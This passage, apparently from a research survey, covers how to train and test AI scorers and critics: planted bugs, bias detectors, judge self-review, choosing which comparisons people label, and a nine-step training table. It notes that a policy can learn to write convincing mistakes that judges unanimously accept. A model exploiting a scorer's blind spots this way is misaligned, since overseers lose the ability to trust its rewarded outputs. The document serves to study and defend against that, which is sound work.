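A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time passes the check in 14% of cases, and one that it never catches always passes. STaR's filter has the opposite effect, because it keeps mostly comparisons that the scorer can already judge. The developers replaced the critic used for this check twice during data collection, so the bugs continued to target the weaknesses that remained. Most of the data contained planted bugs, but some of it was unmodified code.

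Training on well-made flaws may still teach a model to detect only flaws of the same kind. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialised detector that had learned to spot four biases in judges, such as a preference for long answers. When it was applied to three new biases with three judges, the judge did worse with the detector's feedback than without it in five of the nine cases. All three judges lost accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer had more professional formatting. The detector did help with fake academic citations, so some of what it had learned transferred.

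Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdict for a named bias. The review improved on the plain prompt in all nine cases, so a scorer can have useful knowledge that it does not apply by default. For fake citations, a warning before judging worked better than a review afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 62 of 106 mistakes with the warning and 28 with the review. As with commit-first judging, intervening before the judge reaches a verdict seems to help. But both prompts name the bias, so someone has to identify it first.

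Developers can also use flawed responses to test a scorer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors, including a set of science questions whose flawed solutions they revised extensively. A developer who keeps such data out of training can use it to check whether the scorer's rationales mention the error and whether its accuracy has fallen on one kind of flaw while rising overall.

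### Choosing what people label

Human labels help most where the scorer is systematically wrong, but the developer does not know in advance where that is. One approach is to have people label the comparisons on which several judges disagree. At least one judge must be wrong about each of these, so each label corrects a mistake.

If people review only the answers that judges disagree on, they will miss any error that all the judges make. They would have missed every wrong answer that Zhou's panel of three judges unanimously accepted, and they would have missed more as the policy learned to write convincing mistakes.

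A random sample has no such gap, but it finds rare flaws slowly. If a flaw appears in 1% of responses, a developer needs about 300 random labels for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. People who search for bugs the critic misses, as CriticGPT's contractors did, can find such flaws faster, but only the kinds they think to look for. Each method misses different cases, so it makes sense to divide the labelling budget among all three and to collect more labels for any kind of flaw that turns up.

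### A training sequence

The table lists these measures in a workable order. Some steps have direct experimental support, and others are inferred from a model or a related system. The order is also inferred, because none of these experiments combines all the steps.

| Step | Error it should limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set aside a test set with expert labels for each kind of flaw, and never train on it | Blind spots hidden by average accuracy | Inferred. Zhou's hidden answer key exposed inflated approval, but did not sort errors by kind |
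| 2. Teach the scorer to write rationales, filter them with external labels, and try more than one author for the first round | Poor early rationales | Direct but conflicting, from Mahan and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues' Self-Taught Evaluators |
| 3. If the scorer has a reward head, train it on the scorer's own critiques with external labels | Rationale shift | Direct, from Ankner and colleagues and *MuseCritic* |
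| 4. Use human critiques to train a checker, and reward sound reasons together with right verdicts | Right verdicts for wrong reasons | Direct, from *EnGRICH* and other work on rationale rewards |
| 5. Have people plant flaws that the current scorer misses, and mix these with ordinary responses | Rare flaws and known blind spots | Partly direct. Tang and colleagues show that model-planted bugs can do harm. The advantage of human-planted ones is inferred |
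| 6. In each round, label new responses from the policy and keep all earlier labelled pairs | Response shift | Direct for reward models without rationales, from Wolf and colleagues |
| 7. Sample new rationales for all labelled pairs in each round | Rationale shift as the scorer changes | Inferred from Qiu and colleagues' retriever |
| 8. Add self-labels last, and only for kinds of comparison that also have enough true labels | Errors that a majority vote amplifies | Inferred from the majority-vote model |
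| 9. Spend further human labels on disagreements, random samples and searches for missed flaws, and return to an earlier scorer if accuracy falls on any part of the test set | Blind spots that several judges share | Inferred from the shared errors of Zhou's judges |
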